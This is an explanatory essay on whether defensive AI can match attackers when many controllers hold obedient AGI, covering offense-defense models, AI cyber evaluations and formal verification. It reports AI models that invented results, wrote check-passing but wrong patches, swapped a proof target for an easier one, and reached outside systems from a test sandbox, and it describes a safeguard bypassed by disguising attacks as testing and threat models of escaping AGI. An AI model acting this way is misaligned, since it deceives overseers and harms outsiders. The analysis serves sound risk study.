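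Barten and Martin consider what defensive AI could do in different lawful roles. A security company can protect its clients' systems but has few rights beyond them. Police have wider powers, but only after someone breaks the law and only on their own state's territory. They would have no grounds to intervene against an attacker who gained power entirely by legal persuasion. An army can act abroad, but other states may treat its actions as an act of war. A security service can act in secret, but it risks escalation if anyone finds out.

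These limits make Herd's hidden factory more plausible. If it stood on private land in another country, a security company could not enter it, the police would have no jurisdiction, and an army that destroyed it might start a war. The factory's owner might also sincerely deny that anything dangerous was going on.

Barten and Martin note, however, that defenders may have lawful access to money, staff and communication channels, as well as public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. An attacker has to do without these or obtain them by deceit. They conclude that the overall balance between attack and defense is uncertain, and acknowledge that work on these threats relies on extrapolation, analogy and thought experiments because there are no historical cases.

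The asymmetry does not depend on superintelligence. Criminals already ignore borders that police have to respect, and police still catch many of them. Legislatures could give defensive AI more freedom, but Barten and Martin warn that looser rules might be hard to pass and might themselves threaten citizens. The law also hampers some defenses much more than others. It hinders finding and stopping attackers, which Buterin wants to rely on less, but a city can filter the air in its own schools without anyone else's permission.

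### How much of the case needs superintelligence

Other parts of the case also apply to AI near human level. Felix Choussat argues in *AI and Cheap Weapons* that even human-level assistance could help non-state groups acquire weapons of mass destruction, especially biological, chemical and cyber weapons. He thinks AI that is superhuman in a narrow field, such as biological engineering, could contribute to cheap "superweapons". One candidate is mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Natural defenses might fail to recognize them. A controller would not need a generally superintelligent AI for either kind of attack.

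*AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs no more capable than people could have the advantage if they coordinated against humanity, because they could outnumber people and command more resources. Obedient AGIs would be divided among their controllers, so they would not all act together. But a single controller would pose the same danger if it could run most of the copies, which depends on who owns the computers.

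Steven Byrnes reached a conclusion similar to Herd's in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), but with an attack that could come much sooner. As Herd describes it, Byrnes's scenario is an AGI that escapes human control and attacks without restraint before society has fully hardened its networks, mainly by provoking a full nuclear exchange, which requires no new weapon. Herd thought this less likely than his own scenario because he expects AGI to follow instructions and the first controllers to avoid apocalyptic attacks. This offers some reassurance about the first few controllers, but not about the many who could come later. In a 2025 comment on Barten and Martin's post, Herd called nuclear weapons "the gun humanity has pointed at its own head" and the biggest risk.

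The claims that no defense could work are the ones that depend most on superintelligence. Only an AI far beyond human ability could find weapons that nobody can anticipate, and probably only such an AI could run a secret industrial program that defenders with their own AGI could not detect. Herd makes a similar distinction in his comments on Barten and Martin. He says the defenses they and Buterin discuss apply to AGI but not really to superintelligence, so they are a stopgap, though possibly a crucial one, that would improve safety for months to years. In his original essay, he hopes that the first groups with AGI will declare a global moratorium on further development and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept it.

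## Who gains when both sides have the same AI

In Buterin's symmetry argument, defenders have the same technology as attackers, but that does not settle who would do better with it. Even if rival armies both double in size, or rival teams of hackers both double in skill, the change can favor one side.

### When both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study what happens to the balance as both sides invest more. Some earlier definitions treated it as a fixed ratio, so an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense would need $6 million to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can change with the amount spent. For example, a wall along half a border does little because invaders go around it, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value. Their historical example is the Maginot Line,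 the French forts that Germany bypassed in 1940. Cost seems to have been a significant reason France did not extend the line along the Belgian border, so doubling both sides' resources might have helped the defense.

Their model of an invasion quantifies this pattern using a front with ten points, each with room for at most one unit of troops per side. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker masses at a few points and must outnumber the defender there by more than two to one. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker meets only a tenth of a unit at the chosen point and gets 0.8 of a unit through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 units get through. With four, the figure falls back to 0.8, and with five it is zero, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can fit only one.

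Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first, extra resources help the attacker exploit gaps, but later the defender has no gaps left to cover. They list several conditions that are together sufficient, but not necessary, for this pattern. Two of them are that full coverage makes a point nearly safe and that the defender can eventually cover every point fully.

Missile defense probably can't achieve full coverage. Suppose each interceptor stops its missile 90 percent of the time, and every missile that gets past hits its target. If one side fires ten missiles and the other fires ten interceptors, one missile hits on average. With a thousand of each, a hundred hit. A dense enough wall of interceptors could stop every missile, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that anyone could build one, since the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think defensive drones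 are more likely to fill the space around a target because they can hover and coordinate. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. AI that multiplies what both sides can build would therefore eventually help defense in some fields and perhaps never in others.

### A system with a hundred flaws

AI multiplies effort most directly in software. Attackers search for "zero-days", flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. Garfinkel and Dafoe model this search, and a simple version of their model shows how much the same AI might help each side.

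Suppose a system has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other, and the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it (probability p) and the defender misses it (probability 1 − p). The expected number of usable flaws is therefore 100p(1 − p).

| Chance p that each side finds a given flaw | Expected flaws only the attacker finds | Chance of at least one |
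|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | about 1 | about 63% |
| 0.999 | about 0.1 | about 10% |

If AI raises each side's chance of finding a given flaw from 0.1 to 0.5, the attacker gains. At 0.9, the attacker can exploit nine flaws, as many as at the start, even though the defender now fixes ninety. Equal AI leaves the defender better off than before only if it raises both chances above 0.9.

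A defender who finds 99 percent of the flaws has done extraordinarily well by present standards, but an equally capable attacker still has a 63 percent chance of finding one that the defender missed. That is a terrible risk if one flaw is enough to cause a catastrophe.

An attacker often needs more than one flaw. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four zero-days. If an attack on the hypothetical system needed four usable flaws, the chance that the attacker had them would be about 98 percent at p = 0.9 but about 2 percent at p = 0.99. Layers of protection that force an attacker to combine flaws are therefore much more valuable once the defender has found most of the flaws.

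Proliferation also matters less once AI finds nearly every flaw. If ten attackers search independently instead of one, the expected number of flaws that at least one attacker finds and the defender misses rises from 9 to about 59 at p = 0.1. At p = 0.99 it stays at about one, because a single attacker would already find almost everything the defender missed. A world of many controllers is therefore most dangerous while AI can find many flaws but not nearly all of them.

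The example favors the defender by assuming instant repair. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that as AI finds more flaws, the bottleneck includes checking reports and writing and shipping fixes. An AI may also be better at attacking than at repairing. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues found that the side with the advantage varied with the software and the AI system. The example also leaves out new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defense only if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

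### When both sides use similar models

The hundred-flaw example also assumes that each side finds flaws independently of the other. Two sides with the same AI model would probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. If their findings were identical, the attacker would never find a flaw that the defender had missed, however low p was. Partial overlap helps less. If the two sides always get the same result on 80 percent of flaws and independent results on the rest, then at p = 0.5 the expected number of attacker-only flaws falls from 25 to 5, but the chance of at least one is still over 99 percent.

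In practice, two sides with the same AI seem to find only some of the same flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten AI models files containing real flaws that AI had previously discovered. The models could find most of the flaws again across repeated runs, but not in any single run. Four runs by one model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws than one run, and dividing the same number of runs among different models found even more. The task was easier than searching a whole program because the models were given the vulnerable files. The results suggest that either side can find more flaws by searching again or by using a second model.

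A shared model also has a drawback for defenders. If every hospital and power company uses it to check their software, they will all tend to miss the same flaws, and an attacker who finds one of those flaws by other means can use it against all of them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a related problem, in which a fault in an AI model that many institutions rely on creates a risk that does not shrink as the number of AI agents grows. Similar AI on both sides would leave attackers fewer flaws to exploit, but could make each remaining flaw far more damaging.

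### How a defender's early advantage can erode

Defense also involves noticing attackers and shutting them out, and attackers adapt to that. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) models a contest in which the attacker uses AI both to strengthen attacks and to make the defender's AI less effective. The probability of a successful break-in is

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)·d·s)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
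|---|---|
| a, d | How much AI the attacker and the defender deploy |
| q₀ | The chance of a break-in when neither side uses AI |
| h(a) | How much AI strengthens attacks; it starts at 1 and rises ever more slowly |
| δ(a) | How effective the defender's AI is per unit; it starts at δ₀ and falls as the attacker deploys more AI |
| s | The breadth of the signals, such as records of activity, that the defender can use |
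| h′(a), δ′(a) | How fast h and δ change as the attacker adds AI |
| α | h′(0), the rate at which the attacker's first AI strengthens attacks |

The ratio R compares what the next small unit of AI would do for each side. It divides the increase in q from more attacking AI by the decrease in q from more defensive AI. When R is below 1, the defender's next unit has the larger effect. Before either side has deployed any AI, its value is

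R₀ = α / (δ₀s)

so the defender starts ahead if its AI, multiplied by the breadth of its signals, is more effective than the attacker's. Once the race is under way, the ratio becomes

R = h′(a)(1 + δ(a)·d·s) / (h(a)·δ(a)·s) + |δ′(a)|·d / δ(a)

The first term is what the attacker gains from stronger attacks. The second, which Bono calls the erosion premium, is what the attacker gains by weakening existing defenses. This premium is zero when d is zero and grows with d, since a larger defense gives the attacker more to weaken. Each unit of defense therefore makes the attacker's next unit relatively more effective.

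The defender's early advantage can disappear, as in this example with invented numbers. Let α = 0.5, δ₀ = 1 and s = 1. Then R₀ = 0.5, and the defender's first unit has twice the effect of the attacker's. The attacker then deploys enough AI to raise h to 1.35 and cut δ to 0.5, with h′ and |δ′| both at 0.25. R is now about 1.06 if the defender has deployed one unit and about 1.74 if it has deployed two.

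The second unit still lowers the defender's risk. If q₀ is 20 percent, the chance of a break-in against this attacker is about 25 percent with no defensive AI, 18 percent with one unit and 14 percent with two. A high R means that further progress by the attacker would be hard to offset, not that the defender is already losing. R also leaves out costs, because its units measure how intensively each side uses AI rather than how much it spends. Under Bono's conditions, a race with a single equilibrium settles there wherever it began, but that equilibrium can be expensive for both sides.

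Defenders usually have to protect several attack surfaces, such as email, cloud accounts and factory equipment. For N surfaces, the opening ratio is

R₀ = αN^ρ / (δ₀s[1 + γ(N − 1)])

Here ρ measures how much the defender's capacity to process signals is diluted as surfaces multiply, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (it divides equally among them). γ measures how much a warning on one surface helps detection on the others, also from 0 to 1. For ten surfaces and ρ = 1, with the same starting numbers, R₀ is 5 if γ is 0, about 0.9 if γ is 0.5, and back to 0.5 if γ is 1, so connecting the warnings can matter as much as having better AI.

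Organizations can also share warnings, but Bono thinks they will share too few. An organization that shares its warnings bears the cost while others get most of the benefit. Private defenses work partly by sending the attacker to someone else, so each organization has reason to overspend on them. A thousand controllers could each spend heavily on their own protection and still be worse protected than if they had pooled part of the money. This economic argument goes beyond Bono's formal model, whose parameters he does not estimate from data.

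The erosion he describes mainly threatens defenses that rely on recognizing an attack. In their arms-race model, Nagaraj and Lee find that defenders must improve detection again each time the attacker improves, while completely removing a dangerous capability protects against every later attacker. A hospital that disconnects a machine from the internet no longer has to outsmart attackers who would have reached it online. This is a point in favor of Buterin's "armor".

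### Head starts and the cost of defending

A defender with equally good AI can still act too late. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft about whether one AGI will dominate the world or several will survive. The actors in their model are AGIs seeking power for themselves, but its timing conditions also apply to controllers who give AGIs orders.

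They assume that the leader needs an attack time (AT) to plan and carry out an attack. The defender needs a defense time (DT) to prepare, and its AGI arrives after a lag time (LT). The leader wins if

AT < LT + DT

In one of their examples, the lag averages 15 units of time, attack takes 30 and defense takes 3, with some random variation. The leader then has about a 0.3 percent chance of winning. When the lag averages 60 and attack takes 6, the leader is almost certain to win. They tentatively think the conditions that favor the leader are fairly likely, partly because offense seems to have the advantage in cybersecurity when investment is low.

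When both sides have the same AI, there is no lag, but the attacker still wins if attack takes less time than defense. The formula assumes that the defender starts preparing as soon as it can. If the attacker works in secret, the defender may start late, which has the same effect as a lag.

When the attacker's AI is behind the defender's, the attack succeeds only if the attack time plus the lag is less than the defense time (AT + LT < DT). Suppose an attack takes 30 days and the defense takes 60. An attacker with AI as good as the defender's is ready 30 days before the defense, while one who is 45 days behind is not ready until day 75, when the defense is already in place. Even a short lead for peaceful controllers could be decisive, which is a problem for Buterin's proposal to keep everyone's capabilities close together.

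The draft also lets attackers and defenders decide whether to act. An attacker compares the value of winning, losing and keeping the status quo. If these are worth 100, 0 and 50, it should attack only when its chance of winning exceeds 50 percent. If losing is worth 40 instead, a chance above 17 percent is enough. If losing is no worse than the status quo, any chance of winning is enough. Better defenses deter attackers by lowering their chance of winning, but they do little to deter an attacker that does not care about losing.

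Defense takes resources from the defender's other goals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect defenders to almost always accept this, since being disabled is much worse than wasting some effort. This may be true of AGIs that expect an early attack, but it is less convincing for ordinary institutions. If a city faces a one in a thousand chance of attack each year and could buy a defense that stops half of all attacks, the defense is worth at most 0.05 percent of the city's potential loss per year. Many cities would reasonably spend the money elsewhere, even if the world needed them protected.

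In the draft, adding more AGIs makes domination less likely because a would-be ruler has to defeat all of them and divide its resources among the attacks. If each of ten defenders independently had a 90 percent chance of losing, the attacker would have about a 35 percent chance of defeating all ten. A would-be ruler may also be unsure whether someone else is ahead, which makes defense more attractive.

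However, a world that avoids domination can still suffer a catastrophe. An attack that killed a third of humanity but left several AGIs operating would count as a multipolar outcome in the draft, yet it would far exceed Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves warn that people could become civilian casualties of a long conflict between AIs. Having more controllers may therefore reduce the chance of a single ruler but increase the chance of a devastating attack.

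### Whether greater resources protect the defenders

If most controllers are peaceful, they will probably own most of the world's computers, factories and money. The reader who challenged Herd on these grounds also argued that both sides could use AI to grow, so their relative strength would stay roughly the same.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a general version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to gain influence over the future, people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain a similar amount. A group with 99 percent of the resources should then be able to keep about 99 percent of the influence by copying whatever works for whoever holds the other 1 percent.

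In the hundred-flaw example, suppose 99 peaceful controllers search the same system at p = 0.1 and publish every fix. If their searches are independent, a single attacker with the same ability can expect only about 0.0003 usable flaws instead of nine. But if all 99 use the same model and find the same ten flaws, they protect the system no better than one controller would, and an attacker with a different model can again expect nine.

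Christiano treats the assumption as a simplification that can fail. It is most plausible when both sides compete for the same thing. Someone who releases a virus to kill people is not competing for influence, and the defenders gain nothing by releasing a virus of their own. They need a different strategy, which may require far more resources than the attack. An attacker who doesn't want to survive also has an advantage over people who do, because the attacker can make threats that those people would never carry out.

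Attackers can also concentrate their resources. If they hold 1 percent of the world's resources and defenders spread the other 99 percent evenly over a thousand targets, attackers who put everything into one target have about ten times the resources of its defenders. Defenses that are easy to copy avoid this problem. A software fix that works for one city can protect a thousand, whereas every city needs its own air filters.

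Even where copying would work, the defenders might not copy. They cannot copy a weapons program they do not know about, and the law may forbid copying one they do know about. The peaceful majority also consists of separate controllers, who may each hope that someone else will pay for the common defense. The argument from resources is therefore fairly strong when the attacker is a small group that wants to rule and attacks in a field where defenses are easy to share, but weak when the attacker wants destruction and can choose the target.

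### What the historical record suggests

Models like these can make almost any outcome look likely with the right choice of numbers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), Maxwell Tabarrok instead argues from history that the balance has been surprisingly stable through enormous changes in technology. Weapons have become much more powerful over the centuries, yet the share of people killed in war shows no clear long-term trend. Computers have become far more capable and connected without a matching rise in the harm done by hackers. If earlier technologies helped both sides about equally, AI may do the same.

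This is useful evidence against assuming that every powerful technology favors attack. But death rates reflect both how often people fight and how well they can defend themselves. Nuclear deterrence, for example, may have kept deaths low without any real defense. A stable average can also hide large changes in particular fields, such as the advantage machine guns gave defenders in 1914, and an attacker needs an advantage in only one field.

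The record is also too short to rule out rare disasters. If the chance of a civilization-ending attack had been 0.5 percent a year since 1945, the chance of getting through the first eighty years without one would still have been about two in three. Tabarrok's pattern makes a sudden collapse of defense less likely than Herd suggests. It is much weaker evidence about a world with thousands of possible attackers, because until now very few people have had the means to attempt an attack on that scale.

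### Defensive tools that also help attackers

Work on defense can give attackers better tools. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses this dual-use problem. The AI skills that help defenders find and fix flaws also help attackers exploit them, and rules that keep those skills from attackers can also hold back defenders. The same problem arises in biology, where knowing how a virus escapes immunity can help someone design either a vaccine or a more dangerous virus.

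The hundred-flaw example shows why access matters. If the attacker and defender have different chances of finding each flaw, the expected number of usable flaws is 100 times the attacker's chance of finding a flaw times the defender's chance of missing it. Suppose both start with a 0.1 chance of finding each flaw, and a new tool raises its user's chance to 0.5. If only the defender has the tool, the expected number of usable flaws falls from 9 to 5. If both have it, the number rises to 25, and if only the attacker has it, to 45. Releasing a tool built for defense to everyone at once can therefore make everyone less safe.

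The benefit of giving defenders the tool first depends on how they use the extra time. If the defender searches once and stops, the number of missed flaws the attacker can expect to find still rises to 25 when it gets the tool. If the defender uses the delay to search four times, and the searches are independent, it finds about 94 percent of the flaws and the attacker can expect to find only about three of the rest. *HoF-Bench* suggests that repeated searches find more flaws, though probably not as many as they would if the searches were independent.

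Early access also requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. When any controller might attack, a list of trusted recipients could leave out people who need protection and include some who will later use the tool to attack. Whoever keeps the list also gains some of the central power that d/acc is meant to avoid. This is much less of a problem for air filters and similar armor.

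## Cyber defense

Attackers and defenders already use similar AI against each other in computer security, which makes it the best field for testing the case for defensive acceleration. None of this AI is AGI, and some of it is already dated, but the results show which parts of a defender's work AI speeds up and which it barely changes.

To fix a software flaw, a defender has to find it, confirm it is real, write a fix that breaks nothing else, ship the fix, and get users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw, confirm it, and work out how to exploit it. If AI helped both sides find flaws faster and changed nothing else, attackers would gain, because each newly found flaw would stay open until the defender finished the remaining steps.

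### Finding and fixing flaws automatically

The largest test of AI for cyber defense is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final in August 2025, when seven systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organizers planted flaws in programs such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the models could not recall them from training.

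A system scored points for an input that made the program fail, since that proved the flaw was real. It scored three times as many for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working. Late submissions earned fewer points, and teams lost points for inaccurate ones.

Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, which used different challenges, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. The average patch took 45 minutes. The systems also found 18 real flaws, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs, and produced 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java.

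DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including correct verdicts on other tools' warnings as well as patches. Total spending was about $359,000, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that the teams patched. The $8,300 figure overstates the cost of one repair, because seven systems were duplicating one another's work and also finding real flaws, but it is still a better guide than $152 to the cost of getting a flaw fixed.

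Some of this success did not require new AI. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws with a conventional fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it fail. The contestants found 22 that the fuzzer missed, largely because language models could work out what kind of input a program expected. Fifteen of those 22 were in tasks that pointed the system to recently changed code. This is encouraging for catching flaws before release, because developers know which code is new.

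Fixing flaws proved harder to automate. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents the planted flaws along with inputs that triggered them, and two reviewers then read the patches. They found that 20 of one agent's 53 patches and 26 of the other's 57 passed every automatic check but were still wrong. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent might stop the loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing the cause. Other patches stopped the crash but changed what the program did, and a few introduced new bugs. In the contest itself, 84 percent of the winning team's patches were correct, compared with 23 percent of one rival's.

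Both agents used a model from February 2025, and current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the problem won't disappear entirely, because an automatic check only catches the errors that someone thought to check for. A patch that hides a flaw from the software's owner may still let an attacker exploit it another way.

The finalists then turned to software in everyday use. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, the company that came third, told the site that AI now does in hours the security assessments that used to take several people six months. But Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. AI has greatly sped up finding and confirming flaws, and it writes fixes quickly, though not always correctly.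 Getting fixes installed still depends on people who may not want them, or who have no safe way to test them on unusual equipment. Tools that test patches automatically could help people who lack a safe way to do so.

### What attackers can do with the same AI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how well models can attack a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version succeeded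 in six of ten attempts, up from three.

By July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the same ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 against the leading closed models, which they ran with safeguards switched off.

| Model | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
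|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Leading American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

A low success rate offers little protection if attackers can keep trying. If three in ten attempts succeed, ten independent attempts would have about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Even at Kimi K3's rate, the chance would be about 65 percent. Attempts are also cheap. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put the cost of a full attempt at a similar simulated attack at about £65.

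However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. On a real network, each failed attempt might alert someone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the NCSC found current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. This helps defenders who monitor their networks, though an attacker could train a quieter model.

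AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks is also growing quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, which means growth of nearly sixfold a year instead of nearly threefold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI does not yet know whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

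These estimates are rough and depend on a cap on how much text a model may process. Without the cap, the models would succeed too often for AISI to calculate a task length. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the researchers' warning that no single benchmark result precisely measures capability.

The clearest real-world case of deliberate misuse is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, the group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government bodies. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

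Two details of the campaign suggest that obedient AGI would be more dangerous. The operators had to disguise the work as defensive security testing before the model would do it, but an obedient AGI would follow the order without the disguise. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check its work. A more capable system would need much less checking.

Woodward and Rogoyski say the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far have relied on familiar weaknesses: unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. They conclude that AI lets attackers exploit such weaknesses on a larger scale but does not yet get them into systems with basic security in place.

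An incident in July 2026 casts some doubt on that conclusion. OpenAI was testing several models, with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the models were following instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the people responsible had failed to enforce any boundaries. They therefore reject the common description of the models as having "gone rogue". If they are right, a world of many controllers also has to survive attacks that no controller intended, because an AI that pursues its instructions by any available route can harm outsiders even when its operator is peaceful.

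### Giving defenders a head start

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave access only to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could fix important software before attackers had a similar tool. Soon afterwards, OpenAI also withheld its GPT-5.4-Cyber from general release.

Schneier (2026), a security technologist, reports some of the results in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* and in essays with two colleagues. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The best count of repairs comes from the Firefox browser. Its maker, Mozilla, had used an earlier Anthropic model to find 22 security flaws, which it fixed in version 148. Mozilla then found 271 more with Mythos Preview and fixed them in version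 150.

An attacker with the same model could have exploited such flaws. In Anthropic's tests, it turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, whereas the company's previous leading model had managed two. Mozilla had access to the model before the public and a team ready to drop everything else. Mozilla wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Schneier agrees that the technology favors defenders, as long as they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

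A model can report thousands of flaws, but each one still has to be confirmed and fixed. Schneier and his co-author David Lie point out that Anthropic did not say how often the model raised false alarms. Other researchers had found that AI models able to detect nearly every real flaw also report plausible but nonexistent ones in code that is already correct. Every false alarm takes time from the people who have to confirm the real flaws.

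Such a head start may also be short. AISI found that one open-weights model was four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weights models released between January and September 2025. If this holds, defenders have roughly half a year to fix what a restricted model finds before anyone can download a comparable model. Defenders have no lead on some flaws, since Schneier reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that were already public.

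Limiting access to a model also means that someone has to choose which defenders get it. Fifty large companies can protect the most widely used software, but Schneier and Lie worry about medical devices, regional banks and industrial control systems. These differ from the models' training data, so Mythos Preview is probably weaker there without expert help. An attacker who knows the field could provide that help, and defenders with the same knowledge may not have access to the model. Schneier and Lie want broader access for academic researchers and specialists, and they object to a private company deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to protect first.

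Governments can also take such access away. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A supporter of d/acc would see this risk of sudden loss as the weakness of any defense that depends on a few suppliers.

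### Checking software before release

Searching for flaws in software that is already in use keeps defenders in a race with attackers. Some developers think security now depends mainly on spending more on AI to find flaws than attackers spend to exploit them. If that were true, a peaceful controller would be safe only while it could outspend every possible attacker.

In his response to *AI 2027*, Buterin says he thinks the race between attackers and defenders can end. He accepts that a superintelligent flaw finder available only to attackers would find many flaws at first. But once developers have such tools too, they can run them on every change before releasing it, so attackers never see the flaws the tools catch. He supports this with a graph of falling bug rates in code written to the highest standards. The trend line is weak evidence because it comes from an AI-generated survey, but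 the argument that developers can check code before attackers see it does not depend on it.

A developer who goes first has time to search for flaws repeatedly. But even a very thorough search can miss a flaw that an equally capable attacker could find, as in the hundred-flaw example. To rule that out, the developer would have to show that no flaw of a given kind exists.

Formal verification is a way to prove that a program meets its specification. *A shallow dive into formal verification* (Buterin, 2026) explains how it works. The developer first writes the specification, which states exactly what the program must do or must never do. For a messaging app, one specification might be that nobody without the private key can learn anything about the content of a message. Because a program is a mathematical object, the claim that it meets its specification is a theorem that someone can try to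 prove.

Buterin uses a theorem about numbers to show why proof is stronger than testing. In the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each new number is the sum of the previous two, and every third number is even. Testing could confirm this for the first million numbers but could not guarantee it for the next one. A proof can cover the whole sequence. The first three numbers are odd, odd and even. Whenever three numbers in a row follow that pattern, the next three do too, because odd plus even is odd, even plus odd is odd, and odd plus odd is even, so the pattern never breaks. A proof about a program can likewise cover every input that an attacker might try.

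Real proofs about software are far longer, and people make mistakes in them, so a separate program checks each step. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, is one such checker. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones.

Machine-checked proofs have existed for nearly 60 years, but they are so tedious to write that few programmers use them. AI is changing that because it can write both the program and the proof, and keep trying for hours until the checker accepts the result. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* describes a developer who adds hundreds of changes a day to a verified project, often from a phone, and relies on automatic checks to reject bad proofs.

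Formal verification can also reduce the need for trust between controllers. The debate over *AI 2027* showed that people may have to rely on defenses designed by an AI they do not control. A city that buys verified software from a rival power does not have to trust the rival's AI, because it can run the checker itself and read the specification, which can be much shorter than the program. The method works best when the goal is much simpler than the code that achieves it, as it often is in cryptography.

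A sound proof also remains effective as attackers improve, because even a smarter attacker cannot find a kind of flaw in the code that the proof rules out.

Buterin does not expect developers to prove all software correct. He expects AI to produce large amounts of careless code, and thinks this is often a reasonable tradeoff when the bugs are minor. He proposes dividing software into a secure core and a larger, less reliable edge. Programs at the edge would run in sandboxes, closed compartments that give each program only the permissions it needs. If one failed, the core would still protect the user's data and money. Developers would keep the core as small as possible and use AI to make it more secure instead of adding features. His candidates for such cores include operating-system kernels, Ethereum, hardware, and the systems that control connected devices.

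### What a proof leaves out

Buterin's own essay contains much of the case against relying on formal verification. A checker can only compare a program with a written specification, which may be wrong or omit something important. CompCert is a formally verified compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. In 2011 researchers found that it could produce faulty instructions because the formal description of the processor used in its proof left out a limit on the size of a certain number.

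AI can make this problem worse. When Buterin asked one model to prove a statement, it replaced the statement with an easier one. The checker would accept a valid proof of the easier statement, so a person has to read the final statement and confirm it is the one they wanted. For complicated software, that may be nearly as hard as reading the code.

Developers also tend to prove only part of a system correct, and the rest can contain flaws. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* described a dispute over five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries that CE Labs makes and has partly verified. CE Labs answered that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code itself. Both companies could be right, since a flaw can be just outside the verified code. But users run the whole library, so they are still exposed to such flaws, and they may have chosen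 it because they heard it was verified.

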